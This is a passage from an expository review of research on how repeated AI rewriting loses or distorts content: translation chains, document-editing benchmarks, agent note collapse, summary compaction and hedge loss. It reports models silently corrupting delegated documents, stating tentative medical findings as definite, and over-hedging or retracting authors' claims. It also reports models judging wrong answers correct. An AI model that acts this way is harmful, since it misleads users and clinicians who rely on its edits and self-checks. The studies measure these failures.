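Temperature made a large difference to how much survived. When Llama repeatedly translated 30 news texts into French and back at a temperature near zero, the factual score fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Once a chain reaches a fixed point, further rounds don't change the text, so nothing more is lost. At temperature 1, the score was still falling after 100 rounds.

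One of the 30 texts was about fines that UEFA, which governs European football, imposed on the English and Irish associations because of booing during their national anthems. After 100 rounds at the lowest temperature, that was still the story. At 0.5, the anthems had been "insulted". At 0.75, they were "deemed offensive", which suggests the associations were fined for having offensive anthems. The version at temperature 1 mentioned only "incidents" before the match, which is vague but true. A fact-by-fact check would probably pass that version even though it omits the booing.

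Mohamed and colleagues also found that a translation prompt forbidding the model to add, omit or modify any detail preserved more facts than a bare request to translate. Their rephrasing prompt asked the model to preserve all meaning, but the texts still lost facts steadily, with no sign of levelling off by round 100. The tests of temperature, prompts and rephrasing each used only 30 texts.

### Edits that should cancel out

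A good translation leaves a document's content unchanged, but people often ask a model to reorganize a document or change its format. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested how well documents survive a long series of such requests. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

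Checking an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and writing one for every edit would be expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using pairs of instructions that undo each other. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The first instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the second is to merge the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage. The result then goes through another pair of instructions, such as converting the amounts to euros and back.

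Each instruction goes to the model in a fresh session, with no record of earlier ones. The process is therefore a revision chain, although the revision operator changes at every step. Ten round trips make 20 edits. Some edits would normally destroy information. Reordering sections, for example, would lose their original order, so the instruction also requires the model to record that order in a separate file.

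For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that extracts a document's content and compares it with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent of the score, and the tips for 20 percent. The score drops if 200 grams of butter becomes 800 grams, but not if it becomes 0.2 kilograms.

General measures were much less accurate. For pairs of documents of comparable length, GPT 5.4's similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with the programs' scores. Embeddings and model judges both tended to rate damaged documents too highly because a ledger, for example, still looks like one after it is damaged.

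The scores measure how much content survives, not the quality of the edits. A model that ignored every instruction and returned the document unchanged would get a perfect score. To check for this, the team had GPT 5.4 examine 12,409 steps. The models attempted all or part of the task in 94 percent of the steps, and only part of it in 17 percent. Since a half-finished edit is probably easier to undo, the scores may be somewhat too high.

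### What remained after twenty edits

The table shows the average score for six of the 19 models. The last column gives the percentage of chains in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Chains with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
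| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The top three models lost an average of 25 points, and all 19 models lost an average of about 50. Results varied widely by field. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished with at least 98 points, which Laban and colleagues treat as good enough to delegate the work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields.

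A short test can be misleading. GPT 5 was level with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, after two edits but 16 points behind it after 20.

These results describe models available by March 2026. GPT-4o is 16 months older than GPT 5.4 and scored 57 points lower, so later models could do considerably better than GPT 5.4. In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the benchmark as a stress test with little human supervision. The note also says that products can reduce the damage by checking the work between steps, but gives no figures for how much this helps.

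### Why the loss slows down

GPT 5.4 kept 71.5 percent of the score after ten round trips. The share it kept in each round trip rose from 94.3 percent in the first to 96.8 percent in the fifth and 99.2 percent in the tenth. If the share had stayed at 94.3 percent, 56 percent of the score (0.943¹⁰) would have remained after ten.

Repeated tasks explain part of this gap. Each document has five to ten pairs of instructions, so most chains must reuse some, and repeating an edit does much less harm than trying a new one. For example, an edit that removes the comments from a file cannot remove them again. In a separate test, the team ran one pair of instructions ten times in a row. GPT 5.4 scored 94.0 after the first round trip and 87.1 after the tenth, compared with 66.9 when the instructions varied.

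But repeated tasks cannot fully explain why the loss slows, because it had already slowed within the first five round trips, in which no task comes up twice.

Another likely cause is that some documents are much more fragile than others. Suppose that two-thirds of the documents never lose anything and the other third lose 17.1 percent of their remaining content in every round trip. The average would be 94.3 after one round trip, the same as for GPT 5.4, then 80 after five and 72 after ten, very close to the observed 79.4 and 71.5. The average falls quickly while the fragile documents still have a lot to lose, then levels off, even though each document's rate of loss stays the same.

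Laban and colleagues extended some chains to 100 edits, reusing the same tasks. The simple model predicts that the average would never fall below 67, but GPT 5.4 ended at 58.7, so the sturdier documents are also damaged eventually. Assuming a constant rate of loss is far less accurate, since it predicts a final score of 5. GPT 5.4 lost 27 points in the first 20 edits and another 14 in the next 80, and none of the four language models tested had stopped losing content by the end.

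### A few large failures

Average scores fall smoothly, but an individual document comes back nearly intact from most round trips and then may lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Laban and colleagues found that drops of at least ten points accounted for 81 percent of the loss with GPT 5.4, 86 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 97 percent with the weakest models.

These failures also cluster. With GPT 5.4, 13.9 percent of chains had a large failure in the first round trip. If every later round trip carried the same independent risk, 78 percent of chains would have had one by the tenth. The actual figure was 55 percent, which would be expected if some documents and tasks are much riskier than others.

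Large failures lowered GPT 5.4's score by an average of 26.4 points per chain. They happened in only 55 percent of chains, so an affected document lost about 48 points to them. Few documents therefore ended near the average of 71.5. Many were in much better condition, and many others had lost about half their content.

Smaller drops added up to a loss of between 3 and 8 points per chain for all 19 models. The stronger models lost less mainly because they had fewer large failures and had them later. Comparing only the smaller drops makes the weak models look slightly better than they are, because they soon had little content left to lose.

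Scores depended somewhat on the type of edit and document. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, they were lower for tasks that involved splitting and merging files or sorting items into categories, and higher for local changes to the text. The correlations were all below 0.1, so the type of task alone predicts very little. Average scores fell as the number of different operations increased, from 94.0 for tasks with one to 82.6 for tasks with five. Ordinary prose also scored lower than repetitive, structured text, which helps explain the good results for Python.

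### Missing content and wrong content

Laban and colleagues tried to separate deletion, where content is missing, from corruption, where content is present but wrong. Corruption is harder to notice because it can leave a document's length unchanged. They estimated each by counting how much content was missing. If a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with nine and scores 70 percent, they attribute ten points of the 30-point loss to deletion, because one ingredient in ten is missing, and the other 20 points to corruption.

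Deletion caused 70 to 73 percent of the damage with the weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22 to 27 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models damage documents less often, but a larger share of their damage is hard to see because less of it is deletion.

Counting probably underestimates deletion, though. If a model drops two of ten ingredients and invents two others, the total is still ten, so the whole loss counts as corruption. A second analysis labelled individual failures by type and found a smaller difference between models, in the same direction. Deletion made up 28 percent of failures with Claude Opus 4.6 and 43 percent with GPT-4o.

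### Longer documents, distractors and tools

Scores fell further for longer documents. Laban and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 on five kinds of document that are easy to shorten, such as calendars and playlists. After 20 edits, documents of 1,000 tokens scored 91.4 and those of 10,000 tokens scored 59.9. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten.

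They conclude that length and the number of edits "compound multiplicatively", but their figures do not show this. If each of ten round trips added a penalty of 0.7 points, the total would be 7 points, about twice the observed 3.6. Length does more harm in a long chain, but these figures give no sign that the harm accelerates.

The main experiment also gave the models related documents they did not need, such as Hack Club's policy on reimbursing expenses. Removing these distractors raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one round trip but by 6.3 points after ten, so a test that stopped after one round trip would have missed most of the effect.

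Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code, and all four did worse than without them. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3, and the average drop was 6 points. The models had much more text to read. A program can change one line of a file and leave the rest untouched, but the models often used the tools to write out whole files again. GPT 4.1 made only 10 percent of its edits by running code, and GPT 5.4 made 45 percent. The setup was basic, and a better one might reverse the result.

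*DocOps* (2026) tested agents on 210 document-editing tasks and found that they did much worse when a task required them to keep track of many steps and preserve a document's structure.

### When an agent rewrites its notes

An agent may also revise notes on its own work many times, and losing content from them can affect everything it does next. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that used simulated apps, such as email and a file system, and rewrote all its notes on useful strategies after each task. By step 60, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At step 61, the model replaced them with a 122-token version, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent.

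Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. The agent's accuracy without any notes was 63.7 percent, so the short version was worse than no notes. The reason is not clear from this example, but a few general remarks could mislead an agent that treats them as complete. The earlier 18,000 tokens of notes had raised accuracy by only three percentage points. This single case shows that a collapse can happen, but not how often.

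Notes and instructions can also gradually become more generic. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model repeatedly tried to improve its own instructions for testing software. It kept arriving at nearly the same sentence, "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which is too general to help with any particular program. This sentence is an attractor, like the stock phrases in paraphrase chains.

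Their remedy is to keep the notes as a list of separate items instead of rewriting them as a whole. Each item has an ID number and a count of how often it has helped or misled the agent. After each task, one model call identifies what the agent should learn, and another writes a few new items. An ordinary program, not a language model, adds these to the list.

If a full rewrite preserves any given item 99 percent of the time, the item has a 55 percent chance of surviving 60 rewrites. With an itemized list, by contrast, the program copies every item it does not need to change, so the chance of accidental loss is practically zero.

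The program could still lose content when it removes duplicates to keep the list from growing forever. It finds duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are often nearly identical for sentences with opposite meanings, so it could treat "Always ask before deleting files" and "Never ask before deleting files" as duplicates and remove one.

The whole system improved accuracy over other methods by an average of 10.6 percent on agent tasks and 8.6 percent on financial tasks. The new format accounts for only part of the gain, because the system also adds a separate step for working out lessons and goes over the training tasks several times.

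*Editing as Language* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent's full working record. In one example, an agent fixing a bug had read the same function several times. It deleted the outdated copies, kept the latest one word for word, and reduced some earlier search results to one-line references with file names and line numbers, which it could use to look the passages up again.

### Compaction

Most agents still rely on compaction, in which a summary replaces a history that has grown too long. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) examined several widely used coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and found that in all of them each new summary builds on the previous one. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

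The agents usually keep the full history in storage, so in principle they could summarize it afresh each time instead of working from an earlier summary. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, condensing 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 would cost $13 and take more than 26 minutes. The agent would have to do this again for every request.

A summary is a message written before its writer knows what question the reader will have. Computer scientists have long studied this situation as *one-way communication*, and have worked out the minimum message length for many kinds of question. Tirmazi and colleagues' main result is a proof that the same minimum applies to compaction, which limits how short any summary can be.

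Suppose a program uses 200 software packages out of a million that exist, and someone may later ask whether it uses any particular one. A summary that always gives the right answer must identify all 200. However good the model that writes it, that takes at least 200 × log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 200), or about 2,460 bits. Listing the 200 packages by number takes about 3,990 bits, so even the shortest such summary saves less than 40 percent.

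Real summaries can keep far less information than their size allows. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a record of 15,000 items and told it that all later questions would ask whether some item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure that answers such questions with a small, predictable rate of false positives, made far fewer mistakes at the same size. The test is deliberately hard, since prose is a poor format for 15,000 items and a sensible agent would save the list in a file. The test also involved only one compaction. Later ones could only remove more, and Tirmazi and colleagues leave the rate of loss over many compactions as an open problem.

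Some agents select text instead of summarizing it, at least at first. OpenCode, for example, can delete the results of old actions and leave everything else unchanged. This kind of selection can lose information but cannot alter it. However, Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that for some questions a newly written message can be much shorter than any selection that answers them equally well.

### A memory that survived 700 rewrites

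Repeated rewriting can preserve the information that matters. In *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model read very long texts in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, it replaced its entire memory, which could hold only 1,024 tokens. At the end, it answered a question from the memory alone.

With the smaller of two models, accuracy was 81 percent on texts of 7,000 tokens and 72 percent on texts of 3.5 million. The longer texts required about 700 rewrites, so each rewrite reduced accuracy by less than 0.02 percent on average. In texts of up to 448,000 tokens, accuracy was no lower when half of the key facts came at the beginning, where they had to survive about 90 rewrites.

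Yu and colleagues achieved this through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. An attempt succeeded if the final answer was correct, so the model learned to keep the information needed for the answer. Without this training, the same procedure performed substantially worse as the texts got longer.

The model was also given the question at the start, so it could discard almost everything it didn't need for the answer. A model that compacts an agent's history has to prepare for questions that nobody has asked yet. The experiment therefore shows that a model can carry a few facts through hundreds of rewrites when it knows which facts to keep, but not that a whole document would survive.

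### Catching sudden and gradual loss

A program that compared the lengths of the two versions of the agent's notes could easily have caught the drop from 18,282 tokens to 122 and restored the previous version. The same check would miss most of the damage that strong models did to documents in DELEGATE-52, because much of the content was still there but wrong.

Restoring the previous version also does little to reverse gradual loss. By the time someone notices that the anthems have become offensive, the previous version may be only slightly better, so repairing the text requires the original. Keeping every version helps with both kinds of loss, but only if someone compares the latest with the first.

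Some recent systems instead limit what a model can change. *PatchWrite* (2026) restricts each edit of a scientific manuscript to a short passage and keeps the edit only if the file still compiles and its numbers pass a check. The evidence so far comes from 24 very short articles and one model. *RevGuard* (2026) sets the limits of an edit in advance, so that an agent told to change a paper's title cannot also alter the abstract. In its tests with Git, the standard tool for combining different versions of files, some merges reported no conflict but let through faults that the researchers had planted.

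Such limits help most with small edits. They offer little protection when the task requires the model to rewrite everything, as in translating a report or splitting a ledger into separate files.

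## What happens to words that limit a claim?

Words that limit a claim often disappear or become weaker in a rewrite, so a tentative claim sounds firmer than its author intended. This effect is called *certainty inflation*. When asked to paraphrase, summarize or simplify, most models strengthen claims more often than they weaken them. But some recent GPT models add unnecessary qualifications when asked to prepare a text for criticism.

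### Small words with a large effect

A *qualification* is a word or phrase that limits a claim. These invented examples show five common kinds and what a rewrite may do to each.

| What it limits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | The shadow may be a tumour. | The shadow is a tumour. |
| Frequency | The drug sometimes causes headaches. | The drug causes headaches. |
| Precision | The bridge will cost roughly £40 million. | The bridge will cost £40 million. |
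| Scope | The method worked in two Danish schools. | The method works in schools. |
| Cause | Coffee drinking is associated with fewer strokes. | Coffee prevents strokes. |

The topic stays the same in every pair, so a measure that mainly tracks topic will hardly change. The second version is also shorter and crisper, which is what an editor wants when asked for clarity. Human advice often favours similar edits. *Rhetorical Candour*, a guide for academic writers, recommends replacing habitual hedging with hedging that reflects the evidence. An author can do this because she knows the evidence, but a model that has only the sentence cannot tell whether "may" is a habit or the result of an inconclusive test. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) describes hedges of the second kind as "claim-defining rather than ornamental".

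Models can also lose precision when they turn numbers into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities for events such as floods and drug reactions. The models had to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually picked the same phrase for the same input, but they did not reliably pick phrases expressing greater likelihood when the probabilities were higher. In a revision chain, the next step would receive only the phrase, without the probabilities behind it.

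### How often one rewrite changes certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty inflation directly. They took 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which they chose for expressing uncertainty. Five models paraphrased every sentence. The models also rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The prompts were short and did not mention certainty.

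A sixth model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether each rewrite or its source expressed the main finding with more certainty. It could rate either text as "clearly" or "slightly" more certain, or report no clear difference. The labels did not reveal which text was the original, and the model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts picked different texts, Belem and colleagues counted the pair as unchanged.

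To check the judge, they asked 129 people which sentence was more certain in 240 of the pairs. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human view, compared with 0.34 for a typical person, so it is a fair substitute for one reader. But the people agreed with one another only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The rates below count slight and clear changes equally.

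| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-rays, paraphrased | X-rays, for patients | Rises per fall, findings | Rises per fall, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
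| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The first four columns of figures give the share of rewrites whose certainty changed in either direction. The last two give the number of rewrites that became more certain for each one that became less certain. In one X-ray report, the radiologist listed chronic lung disease as one of several possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease.

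Some of this imbalance could arise because a very tentative sentence has more room to become firmer than weaker. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of the least and most certain sources. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano made 50 to 75 percent of the least certain scientific findings firmer, but weakened only 20 to 50 percent of the most certain. Claude and Gemini even strengthened about a fifth of the findings that were already stated confidently.

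Larger models did somewhat better on news. The rate fell from 74.8 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3 to 69.5 percent with a larger Gemini. GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-5.4-nano, and larger models were not consistently better on X-ray sentences.

Belem and colleagues also had the models rewrite 500 complete abstracts. Only 15 to 25 percent of the claims changed in certainty, but certainty rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. They had not checked this version of the measure against human readers, so the single-sentence results are more reliable.

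### Five rounds of paraphrase

Each model paraphrased its own output five times. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round, and the rates then levelled off. For X-ray sentences, the share that had become firmer than the original kept growing. Between the first and fifth rounds, it grew by 13 to 20 percentage points across the models, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 it went from 20 to 40 percent. The share that had become less certain stayed nearly flat.

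The share of sentences that make a firmer claim than the original grows to 40 percent, more slowly than it would if every round carried the same risk. If each round made 20 percent of the sentences not yet affected firmer, and none ever returned to its original strength, the share would reach 67 percent after five rounds (1 − 0.8⁵).

The contrast may arise because the X-ray sentences contain more expressions of uncertainty that can be removed, with 4.84 per 100 words against 1.54 in the scientific findings. A finding with a single "may" can lose it only once, whereas a sentence with "possibly", "suggests" and "could" can lose one word in each of three rounds. Belem and colleagues mention this explanation but did not test it.

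The levelling-off in science may also be less reassuring than it looks, because the rate measures how many sentences are inflated, not by how much. If a model changes "may cause" to "probably causes" in the first round and to "causes" in the third, the sentence already counts as inflated from the first round, so the third-round change doesn't raise the rate.

### Why the likeliest words make it worse

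These results come from models that sampled their words at temperature 1. When Belem and colleagues made the models always choose the most likely word, changes in certainty became 9 to 20 percent more common, and most of the additional changes made claims firmer.

Always choosing the most likely option turns a weak preference into a strong one, as it did with Griffiths and Kalish's learners. A model that chooses this way and only slightly prefers "causes" to "may cause" will drop the "may" every time.

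Lowering the temperature had the opposite effect on facts, since Llama's translations through French lost fewer of them at a temperature near zero. A developer who lowers the temperature to protect facts may lose more qualifications. The test covered only single rewrites, so the effect over many rounds is unclear. A chain at temperature zero may lose more qualifications at the start and then stop changing.

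It is also unclear why models prefer firmer wording. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a model's support for a claim and its tendency to strengthen that claim. Models may instead have learned the conventions of each genre. In the news task, Claude and Gemini adopted openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the researchers' own "We find". But journalistic conventions cannot explain the inflation in plain paraphrases. Later training on human ratings may also contribute. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which a preference for confident wording appeared after such training and the ratings penalized expressions of uncertainty, but that work studied question answering rather than rewriting.

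### "Possible pneumonia"

A doctor may order another scan after reading "possible pneumonia" but start treatment after reading "pneumonia". In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether models keep this distinction. Their benchmark contains 1,200 clinical documents. A program extracted 9,184 pairs from these documents, each made up of a medical condition and the phrase that qualifies it. The researchers sorted the phrases into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and something to check. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked a sample of the pairs and judged 82 percent correct.

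Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b summarized each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient, all at temperature zero. Half the runs used a "guarded" prompt with added instructions to add nothing and to keep uncertain statements uncertain. With the plain prompt, 33 to 55 percent of the conditions remained in the text. Du and colleagues calculated four rates for those that remained, and the table gives the range of each across the three models and two tasks.

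| Rate | Meaning | Plain prompt | Guarded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty retained | Same level as in the source | 34–46% | 43–63% |
| Certainty asserted | Qualifying phrase gone, condition stated as definite | 38–45% | 24–40% |
| Partial certainty | Moved toward certainty but still qualified | 4–6% | 4–5% |
| Over-hedging | Moved away from certainty | 1–2% | 1–2% |

When the models changed a qualification, they usually removed it. Gemini identified the right level 78 percent of the time when given a short passage and the definitions, so its mistakes did not come mainly from misunderstanding the phrases. It was least accurate on "possible" conditions.

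These rates are far higher than those Belem and colleagues found on similar material. With Claude Haiku 4.5, they detected a change in certainty in only 3.4 percent of the sentences in whole X-ray reports, while Du and colleagues recorded over 40 percent of the remaining conditions as definite assertions. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Belem and colleagues included every sentence, and most sentences in a report are plain observations that express no doubt, while Du and colleagues looked only at conditions that came with one of their listed phrases.

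But the higher figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. About a third of the 9,184 pairs are confident denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", and the headline rates include these along with expressions of real doubt. A rewrite for a patient might also express doubt in words that an automatic count misses, such as "your doctors are still looking into this".

AI summaries of hospital records have changed words that limit a claim. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' records. Most of their feedback was positive, and they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. But one summary had changed the description of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe".

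### Asking the model to keep them

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts for scientific findings: preserve the meaning, invent nothing, and keep the original certainty. With all three, certainty changed in 40.1 percent of claims in paraphrases, down from 50.6 percent, and in 41.9 percent of claims in news, down from 64.3 percent. Only the instruction about certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases. The average text was then no firmer than its source, but about 40 percent of individual claims were still too firm or too weak.

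The guarded prompt in the clinical benchmark also achieved less than its rates suggest, because it made the models keep more conditions, which left more to misstate. The models stated 15 to 23 percent of all the original conditions as definite with the plain prompt and 15 to 18 percent with the guarded one (the share of conditions kept multiplied by the share of kept conditions stated as definite).

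A general request for accuracy may backfire. According to *The summary that ate the caveat*, Peters and Chin-Yee found in 2025 that prompts asking for accuracy made models leave out more limits on scope when summarizing research.

Changing how doubt is expressed in the source may work better. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, studied the compression of agents' notes. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), 62.5 percent of such summaries of a dialogue presented an unresolved ambiguity as certain. Kwon hypothesized that a compressor would cut "(unconfirmed)" as phrasing but keep a labelled line such as "CERTAINTY: unverified" as content. He wrote 60 claims in both forms and had two Claude models compress them among other notes.

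Both models kept the doubt more often in labelled claims than in bracketed ones. Haiku 4.5 kept it in 30 percent of labelled claims and 14 percent of bracketed ones, and Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56 percent and 41 percent. When Haiku had to fit eight notes into 25 words, it stored 28 percent of the bracketed claims as plain facts, compared with 11 percent of the labelled ones. Making the bracketed remark longer did not help. The same models did most of the grading, but a fixed judge, a check that used no model and a hand-graded sample gave results in the same direction.

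In a small pilot, Kwon asked the model to restore the doubt it had dropped from its notes. It did so in eight cases out of ten, mostly as a remark in brackets. The next compression in the chain removed these remarks, and the repairs did not change any final result.

### People inflate claims too

The press made scientific findings sound more certain long before language models did. Belem and colleagues cite three studies, from 2009, 2016 and 2024, suggesting that media coverage inflates around 30 percent of findings. One of them followed cancer genetics research from press release to newspaper.

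The study's data allow a closer comparison because they pair each scientific finding with a sentence from a real news story about it. Measured in the same way, 23.9 percent of the journalists' sentences differed from the finding in certainty, compared with 44 to 75 percent of the models' news versions.

This comparison is not fair, because the journalists wrote whole stories, with information and aims that the models did not have. Belem and colleagues also selected pairs in which the news sentence closely matched the finding, which probably excluded some of the worst human distortions, but they did not filter the models' rewrites this way. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that the models were merely reproducing the average habits of science journalists. It is unknown whether certainty would also build up in a chain of people who paraphrase one another, since the earlier studies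 did not isolate repeated rewriting under one instruction.

### When models add qualifications

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that machine revision does not generally make claims more certain. In the study, 12 models revised 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, so that the text would "hold up under peer review". A model then counted the qualifications in the revisions that had no basis in the original paragraphs.

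In paragraphs that analyse results, the human authors and GPT-4o both used words that limit a claim at a rate of 0.04 per 100 words. The rate was 0.47 for GPT-5.5 and 1.30 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra weakened 38 percent of the authors' claims and Claude Opus 5.5 weakened 12 percent. GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9 percent outright, while no other model retracted more than 1 percent.

Whether the models added such qualifications depended on the prompt. None of the 12 models added any when asked only to polish the text. When asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added about 80 percent as many as it did with the peer-review prompt. It added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns.

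Liao and colleagues also ran chains of three rounds, in which the model wrote a critical review of the paragraph and then revised the paragraph in response. GPT-6 Astra had retracted 25 percent of the original claims after one round and 17 percent after three, while Claude Opus 5.5 went from 1 percent to 5 percent. By the third round, the paragraphs had grown to two or three times their original length. In one of these chains, the claim that a network "has better stability properties" became "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". Chains that only polished the text produced almost no retractions.

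Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared a sample of the changes with the full papers. They agreed that 18 of GPT-6 Astra's changes were retractions, and both considered 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary. The added qualifications were warranted less often. Of 60 from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Four other doctoral students found GPT-6 Astra's defensive versions harder to read than its polished ones. They rated the authors' apparent certainty at 3.4 out of 5 in the defensive versions and 4.4 in the polished ones, but AI reviewers preferred the defensive versions.

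The data from Belem and colleagues show signs of the same caution. When GPT-5.4 rewrote findings as news, 15.1 percent became more certain and 31.0 percent less certain. On X-ray sentences, the same model made 16.2 percent more certain and 2.8 percent less certain. Certainty inflation is therefore common, but it varies even within one model.

Published research shows no uniform trend either. Words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8 percent rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models spread, according to *SciZoom* (2026). *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that hedging declined in preprints on AI, statistics and quantitative biology but increased in medical ones. Neither result establishes that models caused the change, and word counts don't show whether a given "may" was needed.

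### Neutral essays made of firm sentences

Models also tend to make an essay's overall position more neutral, as Abdulhai and colleagues found among people who relied heavily on one. This is compatible with certainty inflation, because each statement can become more certain while the statements together add up to a more neutral position.

Suppose a student writes, "I think a pay rise would probably make most of my friends happier, though it might not last." A revised version could read, "Higher income reduces financial stress. Strong relationships are essential to well-being. Money and happiness are connected in complex ways." The student takes a position and qualifies it with "I think", "probably", "most" and "might". The revision has none of these words, and each of its sentences sounds like an established fact. But the first two sentences support different conclusions about whether money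 makes people happier, and the last doesn't resolve the question.

A revision can also cast doubt on a claim without using hedging words. One of the papers in the experiment on defensive writing had confirmed that the summaries in a scientific journal simplify the research more than other summaries do. GPT-6 Astra replaced this conclusion with "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The new sentence contains no "may" or "perhaps", so it would appear confident in a count of hedging words, even though the paper's conclusion is gone.

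## Does another round of revision make the text better?

Another round improves a text if the model can find a real fault and fix it without spoiling something else. Models do this best where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Without outside feedback, they usually gain little after the first round or two and sometimes make the result worse. Feedback such as a test result or a person's comment helps much more. Most of the evidence comes from questions with right and wrong answers, which researchers can mark reliably, so it is only a rough guide to revising letters and reports.

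### A disagreement from 2023

The idea became popular through a method in which a model writes an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) repeated this cycle up to four times with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each prompt included the earlier versions and criticisms, so the model had more to work from than in an ordinary revision chain. Scores on seven tasks rose by about 20 percentage points on average.

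The gains were largest where quality was a matter of preference. When GPT-4 rewrote its replies in a conversation, it judged the new versions better than the first ones in 74.6 percent of comparisons. On school maths problems, its accuracy rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. ChatGPT gave the feedback "everything looks good" on 94 percent of its maths answers, although about a quarter of them were wrong.

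Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that revision made reasoning worse. They asked models to review their answers and try again, without telling the models whether those answers were correct. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one round and 89.0 percent after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8 percent to 38.1 percent after one round.

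*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* explains some of the earlier successes. Several experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could never change an answer that was already right. In one *Self-Refine* task, writing a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, the instructions for revising explained the task better than the instructions for the first draft. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first try, compared with the 67.0 that ChatGPT had reached through revision with the original prompts. Revising then lowered the score to 75.1.

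Neither paper found a real gain in maths, so their results conflict less than their titles suggest. Madaan and colleagues mostly measured whether people or models preferred the revised version, while Huang and colleagues measured whether it was correct.

### What has changed with later models

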